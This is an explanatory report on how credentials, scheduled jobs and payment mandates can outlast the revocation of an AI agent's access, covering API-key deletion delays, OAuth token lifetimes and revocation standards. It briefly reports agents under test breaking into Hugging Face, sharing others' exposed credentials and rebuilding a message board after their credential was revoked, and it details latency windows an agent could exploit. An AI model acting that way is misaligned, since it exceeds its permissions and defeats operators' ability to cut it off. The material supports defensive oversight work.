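# Credentials, scheduled jobs and payment mandates that outlast the revocation of an AI agent

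## What it means to cut off an AI agent's access

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, accounts or payment methods with little step-by-step human direction. It can read a firm's mail, place an order, or hand part of a job to another agent. To act on someone else's system, it needs a credential, which is anything that system accepts as proof that a caller may act, such as a key, a token, a certificate or a logged-in session. Cutting off an agent's access means taking away its ability to act on such systems. The operator (the person or firm that runs the agent) may do this because the task is over, a key has leaked, or the agent has started doing things nobody wanted.

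The main way to cut off an agent's access is revocation, which means declaring a credential or permission invalid before it expires. Revocation can be almost instant when there is one key and one server that checks it, but agents usually have more than that. Some of what an agent received or started keeps working for a while after the operator orders revocation, and some keeps working until somebody notices. Revocation latency is the time from the operator's order to the last action that any service accepts under the revoked authority.

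Most of the mechanisms for controlling an agent's access are older than AI agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, treats an agent as a client application, like any other program that sends requests to a mail server or a database. Agents differ in how they work. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the user typically states a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it works. So the operator may not know in advance which services the agent will use, and operations that the agent has queued can outlast the approvals for them.

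Suppose a firm has a purchasing agent. The agent holds an API key for an outside service and has a standing connection to the firm's mail, which it uses to write to suppliers. It has also stored a nightly job with a scheduler and taken out a monthly subscription, which the seller charges to a card. At 09:00 one morning, the operator orders the agent cut off. That one order concerns four separate systems, and the firm might not run any of them itself.

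### What the agent holds, and who checks it

Every credential has an issuer, the system that creates it and can declare it invalid, and a verifier, the service or gateway that decides whether to accept it when a request arrives. One machine sometimes does both jobs, but much of the trouble with revocation arises when separate machines do them.

An API key is a string of characters that a service gives to a customer, whose software sends it with each request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in a blog post, *Back to the Future*, that such a key does not prove identity, because any person or program with a copy can use it. Copies are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST also says that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, which largely explains why agents have them.

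The mail connection instead uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program use somebody's account without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that OAuth was designed to address a problem with giving passwords to outside programs: people could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all of them. Under OAuth, each program gets its own tokens. An authorization server issues them once the account's owner agrees, and a resource server (here, the mail service) checks them. The agent sends an access token, usually short-lived, with each request. It may also hold a refresh token, which it sends only to the authorization server to get new access tokens without asking the user again.

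An agent that works through a web browser relies on a session, a record of a successful login that the website accepts on later pages in place of the password. South observes that a website can hardly tell such an agent from the human user. If the two share a session, the operator cannot log out the agent without also logging out the person.

Payment methods are the newest thing an agent can hold. Mercury, a financial technology company, gives agents their own payment credential so that they need not borrow an employee's, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes the spending authority behind such cards as ranging from a single transaction to a recurring budget. The payments company Stripe keeps the card number from the agent. In Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to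 pay*, the agent gets either a one-time-use card or a Shared Payment Token, which Stripe's documentation defines as a scoped grant of a payment method. The agent issues the token to a seller and can revoke it at any time. Once the token is revoked, the seller cannot create a payment with it, according to Stripe's *Shared Payment Tokens*.

| What the agent holds | Who issues it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
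| API key | The service that the key opens | That service, or a gateway in front of it |
| Access token | The authorization server | The resource server, at each request |
| Refresh token | The authorization server | The authorization server, when the agent wants a new access token |
| Browser session | The website, after a login | The website, at each page |
| Card or payment token | A card issuer or payment company | The card issuer or payment company, when a seller tries to charge |

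The nightly job and the subscription are not in the table because neither is a credential. The job is a stored instruction that a scheduler runs at set times, whether or not its creator is still active. The subscription is an agreement with a seller. Both can use credentials, and both can outlast the credentials the agent used to set them up.

### Stopping, revoking, expiring, cancelling

Killing the program at 09:00 ends the agent's own reasoning and whatever it was doing on that machine. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) compare the evidence that different shutdown measures give an operator. They rate the exit of a process as weak evidence because it shows only that one process ended, not whether the agent's authority had already spread into remote tasks, other credentials, triggers or queues. In the example, the API key still works for anyone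 with a copy, the scheduler still has the job, and the seller still has the card.

Revoking a credential goes further, but it applies to the credential the operator names. Zhu and Wang list what may remain: other credentials the agent derived from the revoked one, permissions cached by a server, work a service has already accepted, and effects produced without using that token. The OAuth revocation standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), specifies that the server returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or received an invalid one. An operator who submits the wrong string therefore gets the same reply as if the revocation had worked.

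Expiry is useful because a credential with an end date stops working on that date, wherever copies of it are held, without anyone having to act. Until then, expiry does not limit the agent's access. An access token's expiry also does little to cut off an agent that still has a working refresh token, because the agent can use it to get a new access token.

Cancelling a task is a request for whoever is carrying it out to stop. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, both provide for cancellation, and Zhu and Wang stress that it is cooperative in both. An acknowledgement means that the other side accepted or attempted the cancellation, but the underlying work may still finish. This design is reasonable because remote work may already be impossible to undo. Cancellation also does not revoke the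 agent's credentials, so an agent that is still running could start the same task again.

People also confuse revocation with deleting the agent's identity. An agent with revoked credentials may still have its registration and its trust relationships with other services, which South regards as a dormant threat that only permanent removal ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives each agent one of four states (registered, active, suspended, retired) so that nobody treats revocation as deletion and loses the audit records. The two positions are compatible if the operator removes the permissions and keeps the history, which may be the only list of what the agent set up. Practice is not yet settled, and NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) sought public input on how to issue, update and revoke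 agents' keys.

### Why actions continue

Zhu and Wang construct a case in which the operator does nearly everything right. An agent places a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then requests cancellation and receives a success reply, revokes the agent's token, and sees the process exit. All three observations are true, but the queue had accepted the message before the cancellation request, and a remote worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

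Actions outlast a revocation for three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The verifier may not have been notified of the revocation. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two styles of access token. With the reference style, the resource server checks the token with the authorization server on every request, so a revocation can take effect at the next request. With the self-contained style, the token carries its own permissions and the resource server can check it without contacting another server. This saves traffic, but the resource server will accept a revoked token until it expires unless a separate channel notifies it of revocations. Even where servers do share revocations, some may have been notified while others have not, according to the standard. Propagation delay is the part of revocation latency spent waiting for the revocation to reach every verifier.

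The agent may also have passed its authority on. Plain copies of a key are easy to deal with, because they all stop working once the issuer's revocation takes effect. A new credential that the agent obtained by using the old one is harder to revoke, because it can have its own issuer and its own lifetime. Authority that the agent has delegated to another agent, job or service is also harder to cut off. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after its parent changes its plan. Some token formats let the holder make a more restricted version of a token without contacting the issuer, who may then have no record of the new one. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, and finds no clear, immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of these tokens.

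Cutting off everything downstream is also unsafe. In Zhu and Wang's example, the remote worker also serves a second client under a separate, valid permission, so deleting the worker would stop that client's work too. If the operator keeps the worker running, they must make sure it no longer acts on the first client's authority, which requires a record of whose authority each piece of work rests on.

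Finally, the action may no longer depend on the credential at all. A service may check a token when it accepts an order but not while filling it. Zhou and Zhang note that once an agent has submitted a purchase request, revoking its credential does not cancel the request, and preventing the effect requires the cooperation of the service executing it. They add that revoking access to a data source blocks future reads but cannot recall information that a recipient already has. The monthly subscription also falls into this category, because the seller charges the card under its agreement with the firm, without using the agent's API key or mail token.

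The remedy for this is a fence, a check at the point where an action takes effect that refuses anything resting on revoked authority. Zhu and Wang tried the idea on a test bench with no real provider attached. The late action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that only retired the authority at its source. In two runs that added a fence, the fence rejected the action. The test is too small to show how common the failure is in live systems. It does show that retiring authority at the source and refusing an action at its destination are separate mechanisms, and that a late action can take effect when an operator has only the first.

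The nightly job could fall under any of these headings, depending on which credential, if any, the scheduler presents. If it presents the agent's own token, the job fails once the revocation reaches the verifier. If the job has its own credential, it keeps running. If it runs on a system that requires no credential, there is nothing to revoke, and somebody has to delete the job.

### What ends by itself and what does not

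An operator with limited time at 09:00 may find it most useful to ask whether each item will end on its own. An access token with an expiry time will, and a one-time-use card ends when it is used for a purchase. South recommends a similar limit for credentials in general, a fixed number of operations, arguing that time-based expiry suits agents badly when they work at high speed. For any of these, the operator can state the worst case in advance, even if every attempt at revocation fails.

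Other access is open-ended and lasts until somebody finds and removes it. Examples are an API key without an expiry date, a nightly job with no last run, and a subscription that renews itself. Whether the API key stops working as soon as somebody deletes it is a separate question. A payment mandate, which is a standing permission for someone else to collect or start payments from an account, can also be open-ended. The mail connection lasts as long as its refresh token, which can keep producing new access tokens even though each one is short-lived.

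Most figures on how much open-ended access firms leave in place come from companies that sell products to fix the problem. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from one of them, Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but still had their credentials and connections. Some of these had not been abandoned, since an agent with a quarterly job is idle for most of the quarter. But a quarterly schedule cannot explain the 44% that had not run in 180 days. Nineteen percent of the agents used keys and tokens that never expired and were stored in the agents' own configurations.

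The figures are relevant to the step before revocation, which is finding out what there is to revoke. They do not measure revocation latency, because nobody had tried to revoke these agents. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, told Pogorelec that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". The purchasing firm is better off, since its agent has an operator who has noticed the problem. The operator can probably find the mail connection in the account's settings, but the subscription may turn up only on a card statement.

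## API keys without an expiry date, and how long they work after deletion

People put off deleting an API key, sometimes for years, because they do not know what else depends on it. This can happen with the purchasing agent's key even though it looks like the easiest of the agent's connections to cut, since only one service accepts it and that service almost certainly has a delete button. The service may also go on accepting the key after deletion, for a few seconds at some providers and for more than twenty minutes in one test of Google's keys.

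### How a static key works

Dartmouth's *Managing API Keys*, a guide for non-technical readers, compares an API key to a password that belongs to a program. The service that issues the key records which customer it belongs to and what it allows. When a request arrives, the verifier looks up the key and carries out the request if it finds an active entry. It checks the key's age only if the issuer has set an expiry date. Engineers call a key with no expiry date "static", because the same string keeps working as it ages.

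According to *Reducing the risk from misused AWS IAM user access keys*, by the security company Tenable, each access key for the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) consists of an ID and a secret, and AWS shows the secret only once, when the key is created. Tenable calls these keys essentially permanent and warns that anyone who has an active one can use every permission of the user it belongs to. AWS allows each user two keys at a time, so the owner can set up a replacement before retiring the old key. An owner who is unsure what a key is for can also deactivate it without deleting it, then reactivate it if the change causes serious complaints.

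Permanent keys are popular because expiring keys have to be renewed, and if someone forgets to renew one, the program that uses it stops. A permanent key avoids this problem for the person who sets up the program, but leaves more work for whoever has to shut the program down later.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol often recommend putting API keys straight into configuration files. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked credentials, found 24,008 different secrets (its word for keys, passwords and the like) in such files in public code, and 2,117 of them were valid. Google API keys were the most common kind among the valid ones, at about 19%, so the slow deletion of Google's keys matters in practice to people who run agents. The survey in Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents*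 (2026) suggests that firms running agents widely rely on static credentials, though Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned that survey.

### Why owners leave old keys alone

Scattered copies of a key make it harder to replace, though not to revoke. Someone has to find every program that reads a copy and give it the new key before the old one stops working.

GitGuardian analysed data from a malware campaign that had collected credentials from 6,943 machines. It found that a secret that still worked appeared, on average, in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build outputs and the caches of programming tools. Most of the machines (59%) were automated build servers, which whole teams share. In 1Password's *Survey*, 24% of developers wrote credentials directly into code, 20% shared them through Slack or email, and 43% did not use a dedicated vault.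 1Password sells such vaults, so it has a reason to publish numbers like these, but they fit with GitGuardian's findings.

Sharing one key among several programs causes more trouble than copying it. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs. About 30% let their agents share credentials with other API clients. The service then treats the agent like any other script using the key. If the agent tries to access data it should not have, the firm cannot revoke its access separately, and deleting the shared key shuts out everything else that uses it. Only 9% had a process for retiring an agent.

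Postman sorts the companies in its survey by whether they design an API before the software around it, an approach it calls API-first. The API-first companies are better organised in most ways, and are more likely to keep a list of their agents, name an owner for each, and give each its own identity. Yet 43.2% of them let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of the companies that are not API-first at all. Pogorelec attributes the difference to scale, since the API-first companies run far more agents. Postman's researchers warn that the survey shows only a correlation, and that their API-first group leans towards executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do from day to day.

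Postman also has a commercial interest in this subject. Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, describes how the company built Passport to control agents' credentials and API access, first for its own use and then for customers. Its first recommendation, to give every agent its own identity, therefore suits Postman, but it is also good advice, and about a third of the companies in the survey already follow it.

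Without separate identities, it is hard to work out what an agent did with a shared key. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Stopping one agent also does little good if the next can pick up the same keys. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They shared other people's exposed credentials on an improvised message board that agents started later could also read, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had revoked the agents' own shared credential days earlier, but they rebuilt the board by a route that did not need that credential, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,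 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that new batches of agents kept joining.

When a security engineer at the purchasing firm finds an old key in a file and confirms that it still works, revoking it tends to be slow because the engineer cannot tell which services will fail without it. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026), a GitGuardian article in The Hacker News that promotes the company's own approach, describes the problem. The developers who might know are busy, and if an alert contains only a file path and a type of key, they have to investigate for themselves. Knowledge of the key is also split among the teams that watch the code, manage the identities that hold keys, and run the vault. Most firms fear breaking a live system more than they fear a theft that may never happen, so the request to revoke the key stays in the backlog.

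GitGuardian advises owners to revoke an old key only after they have issued a replacement, stored it in a vault, switched every program over to it, and watched for failures. They then check that the old key no longer works. This order is sensible when all the programs that use the key are legitimate.

This order is wrong for a misbehaving agent, because the agent keeps its access until the final step. If the purchasing agent shares its key with five other programs, the operator at 09:00 must either break all five or leave the agent connected while colleagues move them to a new key. If the agent has its own key, the operator can delete that key immediately without stopping anything else. This is probably the best reason to give each agent its own key, which takes very little effort when somebody is setting the agent up.

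### Valid in 2022, still valid in 2026

The best-known figure for how long owners leave keys in place comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. GitGuardian monitors public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. When it finds a credential for a service it knows, it can often check with that service whether the credential is valid. Of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked when it retested them in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

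GitGuardian also reports that 66% of the valid secrets from 2023 still work, as do 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. Owners who revoke a leaked key seem mostly to do it early, since nearly a quarter of the 2025 secrets had already stopped working, compared with only a little over a third of the 2022 secrets. Between the two retests, about one in twelve of the remaining 2022 secrets stopped working. If that pace continued, half of the keys that still work would do so after another eight years. This estimate extrapolates from two data points, and it would be wrong if a single large provider decided to clear out old keys.

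The sample consists of credentials that people left in public code and that GitGuardian could check, so it does not represent API keys in general or agents' keys in particular. People who leave keys in public code may be less careful than average, which would raise the figure. But a public leak is about the strongest reason an owner could have to revoke a key, and GitGuardian runs a free service that emails the author of a commit when it finds one. If most owners do nothing even then, they are unlikely to be quicker to delete keys that never leaked. GitGuardian's own risk models rate about 10% of valid secrets as low-impact, such as keys to test systems, and an owner might reasonably leave those active.

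GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets and advertises them in the report, so bigger numbers help its business. But because a key either works or it does not, this commercial interest probably affects which numbers the company puts on the cover more than the numbers themselves. A second figure in the report needs more care because it comes from customers of GitGuardian's governance product. Of the policy breaches the product flagged for them, 60% involved long-lived secrets that were overdue for replacement.

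Taking down a leaked file does not disable the key inside it, because the issuer's records have not changed. Some owners may therefore think they have dealt with a leak when they have only hidden it. GitGuardian also scanned servers that store packaged software and that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. About 18% of these servers had become inaccessible within weeks, but in several cases the credentials on them still worked.

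### Why a deleted key can still work

Most of the owners in GitGuardian's sample had never revoked their keys, so the sample provides no evidence of what happens after a key is revoked. That depends partly on how large services store their records.

A large cloud service runs servers in many places. Each server works from its own copy of the records, because checking one central list for every request would be slow and the whole service would fail whenever the list was unavailable. When an owner deletes a key, the change reaches the copies at different times. Until the last copy is updated, a request with the deleted key may succeed or fail depending on which server receives it. Engineers call this eventual consistency, because all the copies will agree in the end. The delay is harmless for most kinds of data, such as a photo that appears two seconds late in another country.

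AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, a page about the company's system for managing users and permissions, tells developers that a change made in one location may not be visible elsewhere immediately. It advises them to keep such changes out of the parts of a program that must always be available, and to check that a change has spread before relying on it.

The same delay affects new keys. HashiCorp makes software that can create AWS keys on demand, and a user of its forum wrote, in *AWS secrets engine*, that AWS sometimes rejected a brand-new key as unknown. Pausing before using the key solved the problem, and documentation quoted in the thread suggests waiting 5 to 10 seconds or more. The delay is a nuisance with a new key, but it is a security problem with a deleted one, because servers that have not yet received the update may still accept the key.

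### Aikido's test of Google's API keys

In May 2026, Leon published measurements of this delay for Aikido, a security software company, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. Over two days, Leon and colleagues ran ten trials. In each one, they created a Google API key, deleted it, and then sent 3 to 5 requests a second with it until several minutes had passed without a valid response. They could not choose which of Google's servers would answer, so they picked a rate that they hoped would reach many of them without burdening Google. For each trial, they measured the time from deletion to the last request that Google accepted.

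The deleted key kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a shortest time of nearly 8 minutes and a longest of nearly 23. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of the requests in one trial and 5% in another. Requests succeeded intermittently, with no smooth decline, until the key stopped working.

This makes it hard for an operator to check that a key has stopped working. In the trial where 5% of requests were still succeeding after a minute, an operator who sent ten test requests at that point would have had about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing all ten fail, assuming each had an independent 5% chance of success. The chance of missing a working key may well be higher, because consecutive requests from one machine are not independent if they go to the same server.

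The ten trials used a home internet connection on the US East Coast. Leon then ran five more from three virtual machines in Google's cloud, one each in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. In each trial, all three machines sent requests with the same deleted key at the same time. In the first minute of the first trial, Google accepted 82% of the requests from the American machine, 60% from the European one and 32% from the Asian one. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one. The deletion seemed to take effect faster further from the United States. Leon could not explain this from outside Google, and requests from a machine in Singapore do not necessarily go to servers there.

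How long a credential worked after deletion depended much more on its type than on the service it gave access to. Keys for Google Maps and for BigQuery, Google's database service, behaved like the keys Leon had used in the trials, which were for Google's AI model, Gemini. But a newer format of Gemini key stopped working about one minute after deletion, and keys for service accounts, which belong to programs, stopped after about 5 seconds.

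Aikido reported the delay to Google, which closed the report as "won't fix". As Leon understands Google's position, propagation delay is a known property of the system and not a security issue. Google is right that some delay is normal, since any service that keeps copies of its records in many places will have one, and AWS tells its customers to plan for it. But this delay is too long, and Google tells users in the deletion dialog that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests", which is false for the next several minutes. Google documents eventual consistency for its access-management API, but Leon found no such notice for API keys. The owner cannot speed up the deletion or get confirmation that it is complete.

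The best argument against Google is that the two faster types of key also operate at its scale, so scale alone cannot explain a delay of 16 minutes. However, Leon gives only one approximate figure for each type, and nobody outside Google knows how much work it would take to move the older keys to the faster system. There are a great many older keys, and Google may have decided the work is not worth it.

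The ten trials show that the delay is real, and a spot check a few weeks later found the same behaviour, so a temporary fault is unlikely. But ten trials can't establish the maximum delay. An eleventh under the same conditions would have a one in eleven chance of exceeding the longest delay measured, nearly 23 minutes. Leon also acknowledges that more frequent requests might have revealed longer delays, since the last server to stop accepting the deleted key may not have received a request shortly before it stopped.

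So the advice to treat deletion as a 30-minute operation rests on a margin that Leon chose, which seems reasonable. During that half hour, the owner can watch the page in Google's console that lists requests by credential. Successful requests with the deleted key still appear there under the key's name. Rejected requests are less useful because Google groups those from every deleted key in the project together as "unknown", so the owner can't tell a forgotten but legitimate program from a thief.

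### What an agent could do in the meantime

If the purchasing agent uses one of Google's older API keys, and the operator deletes the key but leaves the agent's program running, the agent keeps sending requests. At one request a second, it sends 960 in 16 minutes. If Google accepts 49% of them, about 470 succeed after the deletion. This is a rough estimate because the 16 minutes come from a trial on the home connection, while the 49% comes from separate trials on the American and European virtual machines. With the Asian machine's 22%, the total would be about 210.

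The other credentials stop working far sooner after deletion. According to Leon, the researcher Eduard Agavriloae found that deleted AWS access keys keep working for about 4 seconds.

| Credential | Time it worked after deletion | Requests sent in that time, at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key, older format | About 8 to 23 minutes, median about 16 | About 480 to 1,380, median about 960 |
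| Gemini API key, newer format | About 1 minute | About 60 |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | About 5 |
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds | About 4 |

Only some of the requests in the last column would succeed, and the AWS figure comes from a different researcher's test, so the gap between 4 and 5 seconds isn't meaningful, though the gap between seconds and a quarter of an hour is.

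The harm from 470 successful calls depends on what the key gives access to. Map lookups would add slightly to the firm's bill, but if the key gives access to files that employees have uploaded to Gemini, 470 calls might be enough to read all of them. Agents make this worse than older software did, because an agent will often retry after an error or try something else, where a simple script might have given up.

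Stopping the agent's program before deleting the key is an easy partial remedy. It prevents the agent from making those 470 calls, but it doesn't affect copies of the key elsewhere or temporary sessions obtained with it. The delay also affects firms that, as a precaution, create a new key for each task and delete it afterwards. With Google's older keys, as Leon notes, such a firm would have to allow 23 minutes after each task before assuming the key no longer works. If the task takes two minutes, then for most of the time the key is usable, it will be a deleted key that may still work.

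### A proposal to let anyone revoke a leaked key

The years that owners wait before deleting a key are a much bigger problem than the minutes a provider takes to act on the deletion. Four years is about 130,000 times as long as 16 minutes. Honea's *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (September 2026) proposed the Open Revocable Key Standard to shorten the owners' wait. Its aim is for every leaked credential to be "dead, or dying" within sixty seconds of being found.

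A stranger who finds a leaked key usually has no way to disable it. GitGuardian has found keys from more than 1,270 providers in code, and each provider issues, checks and manages keys in its own way. Developers have long complained about this, and API Evangelist's *Ory Talos Puts API Key Management Back in Your Hands* (2026) makes the same complaint. Often the finder cannot tell whose key it is. GitGuardian has about 1.3 million secrets that it cannot validate, and it rates 17,000 of them as critical.

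Writing to the owner may not help either. In a joint study with Google of leaked private keys, which websites use with their certificates to prove their identity, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, including large companies. The response rate was below 10%. The researchers then got the certificates revoked by contacting the certificate authorities that had issued them.

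Honea's proposal, summarized in OffSeq's *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (2026), would make it normal to go straight to the issuer. Each key would contain its issuer's name, and each issuer would publish an address for revocations where software could find it automatically. Anyone with a copy of the key could have it disabled by sending it to that address, without an account or a password, because having the key would be proof enough. A key could also carry its own limits, such as an expiry date or a list of network addresses from which it works.

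Under the proposed standard, GitGuardian could have revoked the 2022 secrets itself on the day it found them and confirmed that they were valid. Instead, it could do little except notify people. The standard would help the operator of the purchasing agent less, because an operator who controls the account can already delete the key. It might help an operator who has a copy of the key but no login for the service, or who does not know which service issued it.

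One objection to the standard is that people will revoke keys they should not. Anyone who has a key can already misuse it, but revoking it can do more damage than using it. Suppose a warehouse system needs a certain key to read stock levels, and the key allows nothing else. A thief who steals it could stop the warehouse by revoking it under the standard, but could otherwise only learn how many boxes are on the shelves.

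A well-meaning stranger who finds a key and revokes it could cause the same outage, since they know even less than the firm's own security engineer about what will break. GitGuardian advises revoking last because outages of this kind are expensive. An AI agent that holds a shared key could also cause one if it misreads an instruction and revokes the key for every program that uses it.

The proposal includes a quarantine mode to limit the damage from malicious requests. How well that works depends on what a key can do in quarantine. If quarantine blocks the key completely, the warehouse still stops, though the owner may be able to restore it quickly. If the key keeps some of its powers while the owner investigates, anyone who stole it can use those powers for longer than sixty seconds. An issuer could reasonably choose differently for a key that reads stock levels and a key that moves money.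 It would probably have to let the owner decide when creating the key, and many owners would accept the default.

A revocation address also does not shorten the delay caused by eventual consistency. An issuer could acknowledge a request within a second while some of its servers kept accepting the key for another twenty minutes, as Google's servers did in Aikido's trials. On the figures in the table, AWS access keys and Google's service account keys would meet the sixty-second aim, newer Gemini keys would be borderline, and Google's older API keys would miss it by a wide margin. The standard could also do little for keys that firms have already issued, because those keys do not name their issuer in the agreed way.

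Ory Talos, an open-source server for managing API keys, already lets anyone who holds a key revoke it by submitting the full secret. The example in Ory's *Self-revocation* then checks the key again, telling the server not to answer from a cache, and reports an error if the key is still valid. Few delete buttons trigger such a check. But if a program has used the key to obtain self-contained tokens, Ory's server cannot revoke those tokens.

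## OAuth tokens and cached sessions

The purchasing agent's operator can disconnect it from the firm's mail with a click in the account's settings. The agent may still be able to read and send mail for anywhere from a few seconds to an hour afterward, depending on how the mail service checks tokens. The operator usually can't control this delay, but can often work out its maximum in advance. Nobody outside Google could do that for the API keys in Aikido's test.

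### How the agent gets its access and keeps it

An employee sets up the connection once. The agent's software sends the employee's browser to the mail company's authorization server, where the employee logs in and sees the permissions the agent is requesting, such as reading and sending mail. If the employee agrees, the server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a short-lived code. The software exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token. The Model Context Protocol requires PKCE, which South describes as a protection against anyone who intercepts the code.

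Google tells developers to check which permissions the user granted before using the token. Access tokens often expire after an hour, and the software then uses a refresh token to get a new one. An agent that runs continuously uses more than 700 one-hour tokens a month, though the user approved access only once.

Many agents reach a mail service through a Model Context Protocol server, which logs in to the service for them. South points out that the protocol does not fully standardise this login, so it often relies on custom code. If an operator revokes the agent's token for the server, the agent can no longer use the server, but the server may still have its own tokens for the mailbox. Whether it deletes them depends on how its developer wrote the code.

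### Tokens that a service checks alone, and tokens that it looks up

A self-contained token contains its permissions, its issuer, the account and service it is for, and its expiry time. The issuer signs the token digitally, and the mail service can check the signature with the issuer's public key. If the signature is genuine and the token has not expired, the service carries out the request, even if somebody has revoked the token.

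The mail service cannot interpret an opaque token (the reference style) without asking the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) sets out a standard way to ask. The service sends the token to the authorization server along with its own credentials, which are required so that outsiders cannot use the system to test guessed tokens. The server must check everything that could make the token invalid, including expiry and revocation, and then replies whether the token is active. If the token is inactive, the reply should leave out the reason. This keeps information from outsiders, but it also means that an operator who later reads the mail service's logs may not be able to tell whether a request failed because the token had been revoked or because it had expired.

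A service can also look up a self-contained token, since the standard works with either kind. For example, it could check only the signature when an agent reads a message, but ask the issuer when the agent tries to send one. An operator therefore can't tell from the token's format alone how quickly a revocation will take effect.

Richer allows the service to cache the authorization server's reply and reuse it for a while, to limit the load on that server. If someone revokes the token during that time, the service continues to rely on the old reply. Richer leaves the cache time to the designers of each system and suggests that highly sensitive systems turn caching off. The service must never keep a reply beyond the token's expiry time.

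### Which token to revoke

The revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues requires authorization servers to support the revocation of refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. If an operator revokes a refresh token, a server that can also revoke access tokens should invalidate every access token that came from the same consent. If a server cannot revoke access tokens, they remain valid until they expire, and firms should allow for this delay, according to the standard.

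When an operator revokes only an access token, the server may also revoke the matching refresh token, but it does not have to. If it doesn't, the agent can get a new access token within seconds. An operator who has time to revoke only one token should therefore choose the refresh token.

The server's reply to a revocation request may not show whether the token still works. AuthHero, an open-source login server, does not store the access tokens it issues. According to its documentation, it answers a request to revoke one with the usual success code, without looking anything up, and the token works until it expires. AuthHero advises revoking the refresh token or the underlying session instead. The same documentation says that the login service Auth0 also leaves access tokens to expire. A 503 error means that the operator must assume the token still exists and may try again later, so software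 that sends the request once and ignores the reply could leave the agent connected.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the procedure for a program that gives up its own tokens, for instance when the user logs out or uninstalls it. The request has to come from the program that received the token, which is awkward when that program is the source of the problem. An operator who controls the agent's software can send the request with the software's credentials, but the employee who owns the mailbox normally can't and has to withdraw consent through the mail account instead.

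The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has drafted a standard that would make it easier to revoke many tokens together. *Global Token Revocation* (2026) describes a single request that names a user. The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and should invalidate the access tokens. Because the request covers a user's whole account and not a single program, it suits an agent that has its own account. If the purchasing agent works through an employee's account, the request could also disconnect the employee's phone and calendar.

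### The longest the agent can keep its access

Suppose the operator revokes the refresh token at 09:00 and the mail service validates access tokens locally. The agent can still use its current access token until it expires. If the agent obtained a 60-minute token at 08:55, it keeps access until 09:55. In the worst case, it renewed just before 09:00 and keeps access for nearly the full 60 minutes. If the agent renews only when its token expires, and the revocation comes at a random moment, access lasts another 30 minutes on average.

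This assumes that the refresh token stops working immediately. During the propagation delay, an issuer's server that the revocation has not yet reached could accept the refresh token and issue one more access token, valid for 60 minutes. Access can therefore outlast revocation by up to the propagation delay plus one full token lifetime.

If the mail service checks tokens with the issuer, a revoked token can keep working for up to the cache time plus the propagation delay. Suppose the service caches replies for 5 minutes, and a revocation made at 09:00:00 takes 10 seconds to reach all the issuer's servers. If the service queries a server that has not yet been updated at 09:00:09, it receives a reply that the token is active and accepts the token until 09:05:09. The token's own expiry still applies, so a token due to expire at 09:02 stops working then.

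| How the mail service checks a 60-minute token | Longest access after revocation | Requests in that time, at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| By itself | 60 minutes, if the refresh token stops at once | 3,600 |
| By asking the issuer, with a 5-minute cache | 5 minutes plus the propagation delay | 300, plus those sent during the delay |
| By asking the issuer every time | The propagation delay | Those sent during the delay |

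In the worst case, a one-hour OAuth token keeps working after revocation for much longer than the 23 minutes that Leon measured for a deleted Google API key. With OAuth, though, the operator can know the limit in advance if the provider publishes its token lifetime and cache time.

Each access token has its own time limit. According to Microsoft, its refresh tokens are tied to a user and a program but not to a service, so an agent can use one refresh token to get access tokens for mail, files and any other service it has permission to use. If access tokens last an hour and both services check them without contacting the issuer, a revoked agent that got its mail token at 08:20 and its file token at 08:50 loses access to mail at 09:20 and to files at 09:50.

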